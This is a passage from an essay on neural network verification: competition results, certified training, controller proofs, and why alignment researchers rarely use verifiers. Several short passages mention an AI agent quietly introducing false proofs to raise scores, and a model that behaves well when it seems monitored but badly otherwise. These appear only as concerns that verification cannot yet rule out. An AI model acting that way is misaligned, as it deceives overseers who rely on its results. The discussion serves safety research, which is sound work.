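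The same two people, with a third colleague, also entered nnenum, which Bak published in 2021. It solved 1,378 instances in 2026 and finished eleventh. Vibecheck ranked much higher after two months of work with a coding agent, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to nnenum, which ran without a GPU and entered only about half of the benchmarks.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on the people. Stony Brook University's page *Stanley Bak* lists neural network verification first among his research interests. Bak also helps organise the competition and has proposed several of its benchmarks. Someone with that background knows which published methods are worth combining and can recognise an implausibly tight bound.

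The project also had unusually good material for testing. The competition's networks and properties are public, ONNX Runtime can check any counterexample, and earlier results from other tools show which answers to expect. Willison (2026) argues that the key skill in using coding agents is to instruct them confidently and then confidently verify their changes, which need not mean reading every line. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no code review that gave much better results than any review-based workflow Luu knew of.

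Both are writing about software in general. In a verifier, speed, crashes and invalid counterexamples are all visible, so an agent can work on them with little help. A false unsat is very hard to detect because it looks exactly like a successful verification, and an agent that tries to raise the number of solved instances could introduce one without anybody noticing. The copied ReLU line would have made the verifier simpler and apparently stronger.

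The expertise that still seems necessary is therefore knowing what a wrong proof would look like and how to test for one. Vibecheck is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because it is the only example and experts supervised it. A more informative experiment could give the same agent to a good programmer who has never worked on verification, then test the finished tool on newly trained networks with hidden counterexamples.

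## Which networks and properties are within reach

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier will finish. That depends more on how many inputs can vary and by how much, how many neurons this leaves unstable, how deep the network is, and how it was trained.

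### Why parameter counts mislead

Ladner and colleagues list the size of each benchmark's networks alongside the results:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 of 18 | 15 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 |
| cGAN image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 19 |
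| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 |
| LSNC-ReLU (quadrotor stability) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 |

PyRAT proved 15 properties of the largest network in the table. For the smallest network, it proved no properties and found eight counterexamples. The success rates are only roughly comparable, because the vision-transformer benchmark leaves out most of the easy queries.

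Some of the VGG16 queries change a single pixel. The network's first layer has about 3.2 million neurons, and each takes a 3 × 3 patch of pixels as input, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of them and the rest are constant. The affected area grows in later layers, but the verifier still has far fewer unstable neurons to handle than if the whole image could change. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VGG-16 has 13.6 million neurons, so a query that left 1% of them unstable would have 136,000 candidates for splitting.

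The lattice networks are large because their designer stacked several separate computations into one fully connected network, which put many zeros in the weight matrices. Input splitting also works well on them because they have only two inputs.

#### The size of the region

Suppose each input of the example network can move by up to r from the point (0.8, 0.2), where z1 = 1 and z2 = 0.6. While r is below 0.3, neither z1 nor z2 can change sign, so the network is linear in that region and CROWN's bound is exact. At r = 0.5, z2 ranges from −0.4 to 1.6, so its neuron is unstable.

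A high success rate may reflect the small size of the input regions being verified. In MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robot vision, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 queries on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the camera in these queries moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a real robot moves.

#### Unstable neurons and depth

Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be harder to verify. If a neuron's input w always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(w) = w. The expression ReLU(w − 2) − ReLU(2 − w) + 2 also equals w, but it contains two unstable neurons. The Relusplitter benchmark uses rewrites like this, and PyRAT solved 94 of its 120 instances.

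The activation function also affects whether a property can be proved. No tool proved any of the 45 properties in the traffic-sign benchmark, where many neurons output only −1 or 1. Even a little uncertainty about such a neuron's input can mean that its output could be either value.

Depth adds to the problem because each layer's relaxation error widens the ranges that the next layer receives. If each layer widened the ranges by an extra 20%, they would be about six times too wide after ten layers.

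*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al.) divides a large network into parts so that the verifier needs less memory at a time. A proven limit on one part's output becomes an assumption about the next part's input. On seven networks with 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers.

The hard part is choosing what to prove about each part of the network. In the worked network, if we prove only that a1 and a2 are each at most 2, we can conclude only that y is at most 4. Proving that a1 + a2 is at most 2 would settle the query, but this is as hard as the original problem. Duong et al. refine the assumptions step by step to keep enough accuracy.

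### Certified training

Developers can make a network much easier to verify by using certified training. This method computes guaranteed bounds on the network's scores in a region around each example, then reduces the loss for the worst scores those bounds allow, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on the example itself. The bounds come from standard matrix operations, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten them.

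Interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4 for the worked network. If training reduced both output weights from 1 to 0.6, it would give y ≤ 2.4 and prove the property without any splitting. But the true maximum would fall from 2 to 1.2, which is a problem if the task sometimes requires an output near 2. Certified classifiers lose accuracy in a similar way, because their training penalises weights that loosen the bounds even when those weights are useful.

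Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much accuracy this costs. Its six image classifiers were the product of a method called MTL-IBP, which combines the loss under attack with the loss from interval bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts, of 10,000 |
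|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers often exceed 95% accuracy, so these networks lose about 10 percentage points at the smaller radius and nearly 40 at the larger one. Few people would accept that loss in a product unless they badly needed the guarantee.

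Even with this training, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At radius 2/255, for example, it is unknown whether the wide network or the standard one is more robust. The wide network appears less robust, but if every query that timed out were unsat, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

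The networks trained for the larger radius had far fewer timeouts, although a larger region normally makes a query harder. Training for a large radius probably constrains a network so strongly that most of its answers are easy to prove or refute.

### Stability and safety of learned controllers

Controllers are the strongest application so far. They often have only a few inputs, and engineers can write the properties they want as inequalities. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to turn several standard results from control theory into queries for α,β-CROWN.

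#### What the verifier proves

Suppose a controller π observes the state x of a system, such as a drone's position and speed, and the system then moves to the state g(x) = f(x, π(x)). The function f is a model of the physics. To prove that the system settles at a target state, one needs a Lyapunov function V, which acts as a kind of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The verifier then checks that every x in a box B satisfies this condition:

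V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

Here ρ is positive and κ lies between 0 and 1. If the condition holds, a system that starts in B with V below ρ never leaves that set, and its energy shrinks by at least the fraction κ at each step, so it converges to the target. The "V(x) ≥ ρ" part is necessary because the verifier accepts only boxes, while the set where V is below ρ usually has curved edges. Without it, the energy would have to fall throughout the box, and that condition often fails even when the controller is stable.

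The network from the worked example can serve as a Lyapunov function, since it outputs |x2| when x1 is fixed at 0. If the state x2 would grow by 20% per step without control, and the controller subtracts 0.7·x2, the next state is 1.2·x2 − 0.7·x2 = 0.5·x2. The energy |x2| therefore halves at every step, and the condition holds with κ = 0.5.

Numerical bounds are hard to use at the target, where both sides of the inequality are zero. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues therefore leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters this region in finite time and stays there.

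Safety proofs use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. The verifier proves that h falls no faster than a rate proportional to its value, so h can never cross zero. Li and colleagues also give conditions for proving that nearby trajectories move closer together.

#### Which physical system the proof covers

All these proofs take the model f as given. In LSNC-ReLU, the 275-parameter benchmark, f is itself a small network trained to approximate the equations of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. A proof for this model does not automatically hold for the equations, let alone for a real drone in wind. If the state in the example above actually grew by 80% per step instead of 20%, the next state would be 1.1·x2, and the system would diverge even though the proof was correct.

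The tutorial offers a partial remedy by adding a disturbance w to the model. The energy may then rise a little at each step, as long as

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w),

where f now includes the controller and ψ(w) never exceeds κρ. The system may no longer settle exactly at the target, but it stays in the region where V is at most ρ. In the example, with ρ = 1 and ψ(w) = |w|, the proof covers disturbances of up to 0.5. A true growth rate of 60% would shift the next state by at most 0.4, so the proof would still apply. At 80%, the shift could reach 0.6 and it would not. Engineers have to establish the limit on w by measurement, since no verifier can supply it.

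When a system uses a camera, the verification also includes a model of the camera. The taxiing aircraft in LinearizeNN steers from images, which a generative network produces from two position variables and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Having only these four inputs makes the query small enough to solve, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

Within these limits, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 LSNC-ReLU queries. Three tools solved all 12 queries in cersyve, which checks safety certificates over the whole state space of systems with two to six state variables. Certified training also helps. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

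### Language models

A claim about every text is much harder to check than one about a box of sensor readings. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text the claim covers. A practical proof needs a set of texts with enough structure to analyse as a whole, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

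The paper argues that language models are poorly suited to training that makes a model's output change only slowly as its input changes. Some tasks require attention to switch sharply between tokens, and pessimistic bounds on the rate of change compound across layers. Certified training could therefore reduce language models' abilities even more than it reduces those of image classifiers.

Most existing proofs instead cover a small region around the embedding (numerical representation) of one text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) certifies fairness this way, by checking that the computed set of outputs does not overlap a set of unsafe ones. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA in the same way. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on bounds for large GPT models in a project called ZonoGPT.

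#### Small classifiers over sentence embeddings

In safeNLP, the competition's main language benchmark, verifiers check a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, not a language model. An unverified model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into an embedding, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers. The classifier sorts these embeddings into two classes. One version detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other detects medical queries.

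Each query uses the smallest box that contains the embeddings of variations of a sentence, made by changing its characters, words or phrasing. The property is that the network assigns every point in the box to the positive class. Of the 1,080 queries, 418 are unsat and 662 have counterexamples, even though the networks were trained against attacks in such boxes.

A counterexample here may not matter, because there may be no sentence with that embedding. A proof may also fail to cover every paraphrase, because some could fall outside the box. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real objects and the numbers a network receives the embedding gap.

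#### Next-token predictions

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses all 124 million parameters of GPT-2 to check whether the model's top-ranked next token stays the same for every change to the text's embedding within a small radius. At the largest radius, 0.002, the method certified this property for 40% of the 50 texts tested.

These certificates depend on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 gave some false certificates, while a factor of 2 gave none in tests on 150 texts, including 100 for a smaller model. That is encouraging, but a method that relies on such tests for its correctness is not sound in the usual sense. The regions are also so small that they almost certainly contain no other text, since the embeddings of different tokens normally differ by much more than 0.002. GPT-3, released in 2020, was already about 1,400 times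 larger than this version of GPT-2.

#### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithm a network's weights implement. A correct explanation can shorten a proof. In the worked network, both output weights are positive, so y is a convex function of the inputs and reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. Checking the four corners therefore proves that y is at most 2. Four checks would still be enough if the network had a hundred such neurons.

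*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list of K. The paper proves a lower limit on accuracy, the share of all possible lists for which the model gives the right answer. Unlike the usual verification query, this property allows some errors. The simplest proof is to try every list, but there are already 16.8 million lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

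"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" presents 102 proof strategies and tests them on small transformers trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter lower bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was the small, apparently patternless part of the weights that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume the worst case for this part at every step, and the resulting errors compound. This seems likely to be a serious problem for large models, where explanations leave out much more.

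Other researchers check individual circuits, which are the parts of a network that appear to carry out one task. They may check that a circuit gives the same answer as an explicit set of rules on every input in a small, finite set, or that removing a certain connection changes the answer. One such project used transformers with attention and normalisation functions chosen so that a constraint solver could represent them. If a solver cannot handle a circuit, researchers can verify a simpler substitute, but they must also show that the substitute behaves like the original.

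### Why honesty is hard to specify

Even a fast verifier needs a formula to check, and there is no accepted formula for honesty or the absence of deception. Suppose two models both answer "Yes" when asked whether a bridge is safe, but the first has learned that it is safe and the second has learned that it is not. Only the second is deceiving the user. Because their inputs and outputs are identical, no condition on inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them.

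Truth is easier to specify than honesty, at least in some areas. For example, one can define the correct answer to every addition problem up to a certain size. But the truth of "the meeting is at three" depends on facts outside the text, and an honest model can also be wrong.

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to refer to hidden values, so one could in principle write "if the model internally represents a statement as false, it does not assert that statement". This property requires one rule that translates hidden values into beliefs and another that translates text into assertions. Both rules would probably be learned from data and have errors. A verifier could prove the formula without showing that either rule is correct.

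Some narrower properties are easier to write down. For example, a model should give the same answer whether or not the prompt indicates that someone is monitoring it. Checking this means comparing two runs of one network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 supports. But the query would have to list the signs of monitoring, and a proof would not cover any sign missing from the list. There is also no precise definition of a realistic conversation.

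### Verifying probes and filters

One alternative is to verify a small component that monitors the model, such as a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden values as input and might, for example, estimate whether a statement is deceptive. A linear probe is a weighted sum of hidden values, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range over a box of those values, and there is little need for a verifier.

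Showing which hidden values a given set of texts can produce is hard and requires bounds on the model itself. Verifying the probe can establish that it is stable under small changes, which is useful if an attacker can make such changes. It can't establish that the probe detects deception, which has to be tested by experiment.

A filter that screens text before it reaches a larger model is a more practical target, and safeNLP's developers suggest this use. Their networks are already small enough to verify. However, a filter that classified every input as positive would satisfy all 1,080 safeNLP properties, so a useful specification must also require the filter to let harmless text through. The embedding model would still be unverified, and an attacker could look for a phrasing whose embedding falls outside the verified boxes.

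Verification is most convincing for a filter whose inputs have a fixed meaning, such as the amount and destination of a payment that an AI agent attempts. But if engineers can state exactly which payments to block, they can often enforce the rule with a few lines of ordinary code instead of a neural network. A learned filter is most useful when the rule depends on what a text means, and such rules are the hardest to specify.

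## Why few alignment researchers use these tools

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. Most now study large language models, and few seem to use neural network verifiers. The people who build verifiers also say they work on AI safety, but they are a small academic community that developed its methods for aircraft, robots and image classifiers.

### Who builds verifiers

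Eleven teams entered the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, since Stony Brook and Vanderbilt each entered two. Ladner and colleagues list no AI company among the teams' affiliations. Eleven of the tools come only from universities, PyRAT comes from Université Paris-Saclay and the French research institute CEA-List, and Agate's developer has no listed affiliation.

Some of the teams are tiny, with two people on ACT and one on Agate. The winning team, α,β-CROWN, lists nine members, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and five other contributors. VNN-COMP's website gives a total of "50+ participants" over eight years. That excludes people who only use verifiers, whom nobody counts.

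Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex, opened the community's mailing list, vnn-list, in April 2019. By February 2026 it had 27 conversations, about four a year, and two people, Taylor Johnson and Guy Katz, had started 13 of them. Most of the 27 are calls for papers and competition notices. Technical discussion happens elsewhere, such as on the competition's GitHub pages, so the low traffic suggests a small group of organisers more than an inactive field.

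The money comes largely from public science and defence agencies, including the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German research foundation DFG. MathWorks and Safe Intelligence, a verification start-up, have also been sponsors. The competition itself costs little to run. At the earlier estimate of $440 per tool, one run of all 13 tools would cost at most about $5,700, although repeated test runs add to that. Ladner and colleagues give the cost of renting Amazon's machines as one reason for letting teams test on their own servers.

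The results come out each summer at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), held alongside CAV, a leading conference on computer-aided verification. Alignment researchers more often publish on the Alignment Forum or at machine-learning conferences. Some verification papers appear at those conferences too, including CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, which were all at NeurIPS, one of the largest. In January 2026 the organisers also ran a half-day session at AAAI, a general AI conference, where newcomers could use notebooks to run a verifier and prepare a benchmark.

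### How far the two groups overlap

Author lists suggest that verification and alignment researchers form two separate groups, though a count of shared authors and citations across both literatures would be a much better measure. Four of the nine organisers who wrote the 2026 competition report also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Cordeiro and colleagues, which has eleven authors. None of the nine co-wrote "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that did most to bring formal proof into the alignment debate. However, its co-authors do include Barrett and Christian Szegedy, whose work on adversarial examples gave the verification field the property it most often checks.

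Alignment researchers also seem to use "formal verification" mainly to mean other methods. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists model checking, theorem proving, static analysis and symbolic execution as typical methods of formal verification. These are mostly techniques for analysing conventional software, and the list doesn't include network verifiers.

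An alignment newsletter has a similar emphasis. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covers new benchmarks for AI-written code with proofs. At the end of that year, the newsletter became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). The editor said the old framing was "very scifi" and there was more to gain from obvious, uncontroversial work on security. The first issue under the new name discusses a hypervisor (the program that keeps virtual machines apart) with a published proof, and several more benchmarks for proofs about programs.

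So some alignment researchers are clearly interested in formal methods. What needs explaining is why that interest seldom extends to α,β-CROWN or Marabou.

### Testing the explanations

#### Different systems and different threats

Verification researchers and alignment researchers study different systems. Early notices on the vnn-list mailing list advertised a workshop on "ML-enabled autonomous systems", and the benchmarks in the verification competition, VNN-COMP, are still largely controllers and classifiers. The benchmarks closest to a chatbot are roughly its sentence classifiers, which have 128 hidden neurons. Defence funding probably reinforces this focus, because an air force has uses for a verified flight controller.

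Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties studied in neural network verification into three groups. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, concern small regions around known inputs. Hyper-properties, such as the requirement that two networks behave alike, must hold for any input. Domain-specific properties, such as the ACAS Xu rules, come from what the inputs and outputs mean. An alignment researcher could use hyper-properties, for instance to show that retraining a model changed only what it was meant to change. But that requires a proof over every possible text, which is far beyond current tools.

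A typical query also assumes that the threat comes from outside the network, such as a noisy sensor or an attacker who alters an image, and that the user knows roughly how large the disturbance can be. Many alignment researchers worry about the network itself. A model might behave well whenever it seems to be under test and badly when it has an opportunity, and checking the inputs near a test input would not cover that case. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, are closer to the usual setting because there is an outside attacker. But a jailbreak can be any text, so the possible jailbreaks don't fit within a small range of inputs.

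This explanation fits the evidence well. It also accounts for the narrow exceptions, such as learned controllers, where both groups could agree on what to prove, but few alignment researchers work on them.

#### Skills and settings

Formal methods have a reputation for needing years of training, which was largely deserved for proofs about software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites their slowness and need for expertise as the historical obstacles to using them at scale.

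Network verifiers have always searched for proofs automatically. A user of α,β-CROWN supplies a PyTorch model, input ranges and a condition to check, and never writes a proof step. Alignment researchers use PyTorch every day, so lack of training is unlikely to stop them from trying a verifier, though it may stop them from building one or judging its soundness.

These verifiers are a nuisance to configure, as the long list of settings in α,β-CROWN shows, but people who train language models put up with worse when they expect a useful result. The specification format, VNN-LIB, may discourage more newcomers than the settings do. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it cannot refer to a dataset, so a user who wants to check robustness around 10,000 images must generate the queries with a separate script. CAISAR and Vehicle can both attach a dataset directly. Either obstacle takes days to overcome,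 which is not enough to keep a whole field away.

#### Venues, funders and jobs

Separate conferences and funders make alignment and verification researchers less likely to meet by chance. They may well be as much a result of the fields' separation as a cause, since people go where others work on their problem. The separation is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy, long a major funder of alignment research, has supported Gagandeep Singh of UIUC, who works on formal guarantees for AI. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists VNN-COMP among its sources.

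There is little evidence about hiring. vnn-list carried three job notices, all in 2019, two from Oxford and one from HRL Laboratories, an industrial research centre, but the list had too few messages to show how much hiring there was. DeepMind employed people on this subject for several years. They published work on training with interval bounds and a verification library called jax_verify, so at least one leading laboratory knew the methods well. If the laboratories now hire few specialists, the most likely reason is that they do not expect the methods to work on their main products.

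#### The judgement that verification will not scale

In a talk abstract for the *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (2026), a seminar on guaranteed safe AI, Singh writes that formal verification is "often dismissed as too rigid, complex, or unscalable for frontier AI ...", and that developers turn to benchmarks and red teaming instead.

Doubts about the usefulness of verifiers are mostly justified so far for language models. Existing proofs about GPT-2 cover only tiny changes to a text's embedding, and nobody has expressed honesty as a formula that a verifier could check. But these doubts go too far when applied to small networks with a handful of inputs, where verifiers often finish within seconds.

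Scale and the lack of specifications are separate obstacles. A verifier a million times faster would greatly help someone certifying an image classifier, but someone worried about deception would still not know what property to verify. That is why progress on the competition's benchmarks has attracted so little attention from alignment researchers, and why further progress on them may not attract much either.

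### The argument over guaranteed safety

#### World models and their limits

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does not. The stability proofs for quadrotors already have this structure, with flight equations as the world model and α,β-CROWN as the verifier, but the world model for a general assistant would have to include people.

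Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects to the proposal to formally verify AI safety by comparing it with the calculations structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Those calculations are useful, but engineers don't treat them as proofs about the bridge. A proof concerns a symbolic description, and the description of a virus or a society will be incomplete.

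Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he and the physicist Max Tegmark want engineers to design systems with proof in mind, rather than try to prove things about existing ones. He also reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for applications in safety.

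The forecast about theorem proving has held up. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that people now ask what it costs to produce verified mathematics with AI and who can afford it, rather than whether it can be done. But this answers only part of Dickson's case, because cheap proofs remove the labour of proving without making the world model more accurate. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls this the "world-spec gap" and gives side channels as an example. A program can satisfy its specification while an attacker learns its secrets from something the specification omits, such as how long the program takes to run.

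Dickson's objection to guarantees for open-ended systems is persuasive, but it has less force where engineers already trust a model of the physics and can measure how far reality departs from it. Network verifiers have had their best results in those settings.

#### Replacing the network with code

In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose a way to avoid verifying neural networks. A network would learn a task, and AI would then extract what the network had learned as ordinary code. Engineers would prove the code correct and deploy it in place of the network.

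The worked network shows the attraction. Its output equals

```
max(0, 2*x1, x1 + abs(x2))
```

On the square, none of the three terms can exceed 2, so y stays below 2.5. This proof needs no relaxation or branching. Since the code would run instead of the network, an extraction error could make the code less accurate than the network but could not invalidate a proof about the code.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) extracted working programs from small recurrent networks for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks the networks had learned. Those tasks have short programs, but it is unclear whether most of what a language model knows has any compact form. Unexplained weights weakened the compact proofs of small transformers, which is a reason for doubt. If extraction did work at scale, researchers would have little need for tools like α,β-CROWN, so those who find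 this plan convincing have no particular reason to learn them.

#### The verification researchers' diagnosis

Cordeiro and colleagues blame the field for concentrating on fast algorithms and treating languages and software support as secondary. As a result, they argue, training and verification run as two parallel processes with no dependable link between them.

Robustness can be defined in more than one way. One definition requires the outputs to move by at most δ when the input changes slightly, while another requires the predicted class to stay the same. If a small change to an image turns scores of 0.51 and 0.49 into 0.49 and 0.51, each score has moved by only 0.02. This satisfies the first definition with δ = 0.05 but violates the second, because the predicted class has changed. If an engineer trains a network for the first property and tries to verify the second, the proof may fail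 for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

Their remedy is a single specification that a compiler turns into both a training objective and verifier queries. They also want the guarantee to carry over from the idealised network to the program that runs, and then to the larger system around it. This would help a team that knows which property it wants, but it would do much less for alignment researchers, whose main difficulty is working out which property to verify.

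### Why proofs about software spread faster

Network verification stayed largely in its own community, while AI transformed the verification of ordinary programs. In late 2025, *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* summarised a benchmark in which AI had to write code to meet each of 12,504 formal specifications and prove it correct. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust with the Verus verifier, and 27% in the proof language Lean.

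Less than a year later, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs are about the libraries' compiled code and run to 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes one person who used consumer AI subscriptions to build and verify a system, from application software down to a chip design, in five weeks. Earlier verified systems had taken expert teams years. That person was a formal-methods specialist, and the paper does not claim that others would get the same result.

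These projects verify code, whereas α,β-CROWN and Marabou verify the function that a network's weights define:

| | Network verifiers | Proofs about software |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the weights | the code that surrounds or runs them |
| Example of a property | y stays below 2.5 on the square | the program never writes outside its own memory |
| Who finds the proof | an automatic search | a specialist or, increasingly, an AI |
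| Main obstacles | unstable neurons, missing specifications | cost, which is falling quickly |

The third row helps explain why the surge has not carried over to network verification. AI removed a bottleneck in software verification, the human labour of writing proofs, but network verification never had that bottleneck. An AI can help write a better verifier, as Vibecheck shows, but that verifier must still work through the same growing tree of subproblems.

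Most network verifiers also produce nothing that a separate program could check, so a user has to trust the verifier's code, whoever wrote it. By contrast, the ARIA funding call behind one of the new projects states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small, reliable program checks whatever proof the AI writes.

#### Securing the machinery around a model

Funders and policy researchers have mostly asked for software verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* divides the programme into long-term foundations for AI-enabled formal methods and applications of methods that already work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for verified hypervisors, verified audit logs and provable limits on how much data an AI agent can send out of a network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends formal methods for the most critical components of the data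 centers where models run.

The June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving belongs to the same line of work. It concerns whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Optimism among those experts would therefore not be evidence that anyone can verify a language model's behaviour. The survey also can't show why few alignment researchers use neural network verifiers, because its respondents were formal-methods experts.

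Verification suits an alignment researcher's threat model surprisingly well. A proof that an agent cannot upload more than a megabyte a day holds whether or not the agent is honest, and engineers can state the limit without defining honesty. Such a limit reduces the damage a bad model can do but doesn't improve the model itself.

The interest in verified infrastructure is also the best available test of the explanations above. Many of those who want it come from the same institutions and funders as other alignment researchers, and they readily took up formal methods once the properties were easy to state and the proofs were practical. If they had disliked formal methods in general, or not known about them, they would have avoided proofs about software as well as proofs about networks. This suggests that few alignment researchers use network verifiers because of limits on what the tools can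 prove and about which systems. The comparison is imperfect because AI assistance also made software proofs easier for people without training in formal methods.

### People and projects that cross the divide

Barrett's work links the two most directly, since it includes Reluplex and Marabou as well as "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". Singh helped develop the network verifier ERAN and now works on frontier models. His May 2026 talk promised certificates for properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. Guarantees over whole conversations are usually statistical, so they bound how often a harmful answer appears but cannot rule one out. A month later, PLDI 2026, a major programming languages conference, had another UIUC talk on the same theme as a keynote, which included agents that provably obey formal constraints.

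Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the expert survey, comes from alignment research. In an August 2026 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), he said he was chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution, after working at several AI laboratories and Britain's AI Security Institute. Much of the debate was about scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' compact proofs also came from alignment research and took their proof strategy from interpretability.

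Keystone, a project funded by ARIA, may be the most useful meeting point between verification and alignment research. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes the project's goal as software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. The specification is unusually clear for such a large system, because a transformer computes the next token as a well-defined function of its weights and the preceding tokens. However, a correct server will still return a deceptive answer if the weights encode one.

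For an already verified network, a proof about the server could provide a guarantee that is now missing, a limit on how far the running program strays from the real-valued network. An unsat answer with enough margin would then cover the program too. Cordeiro and colleagues ask for this kind of connection. Building it takes people who understand both verifiers and the software that serves models.

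### What a newcomer would have to learn

An alignment researcher who already knows PyTorch could run a first query in an afternoon, but learning to choose a question takes longer. The researcher has to translate a question such as "Is this monitor reliable?" into a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then judge whether a proof over that region would change anyone's mind. Researchers also benefit from learning early to estimate the number of unstable neurons and to check the verifier's assumptions about arithmetic.

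A small filter on an AI agent's payments would make a good first project. An alignment researcher could propose it as a competition benchmark without entering a verifier. The people who know the tools best would then tune them for it, and the researcher would learn whether the tools can verify the desired property.

Verification researchers who move into alignment have to get used to working without specifications. Verification benchmarks come with a property to prove, whereas much of the work in alignment is finding out what a model is doing and which behaviour would be dangerous, often through experiments that don't produce proofs. They would need to know how transformers process text, how developers train them with human and automated feedback, and what interpretability researchers can and cannot read from hidden values. They would also have to justify their choice of region. A proof that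 a change of 0.002 in an embedding leaves a model's next token the same may be a technical achievement, but an alignment researcher will ask which failure it prevents.
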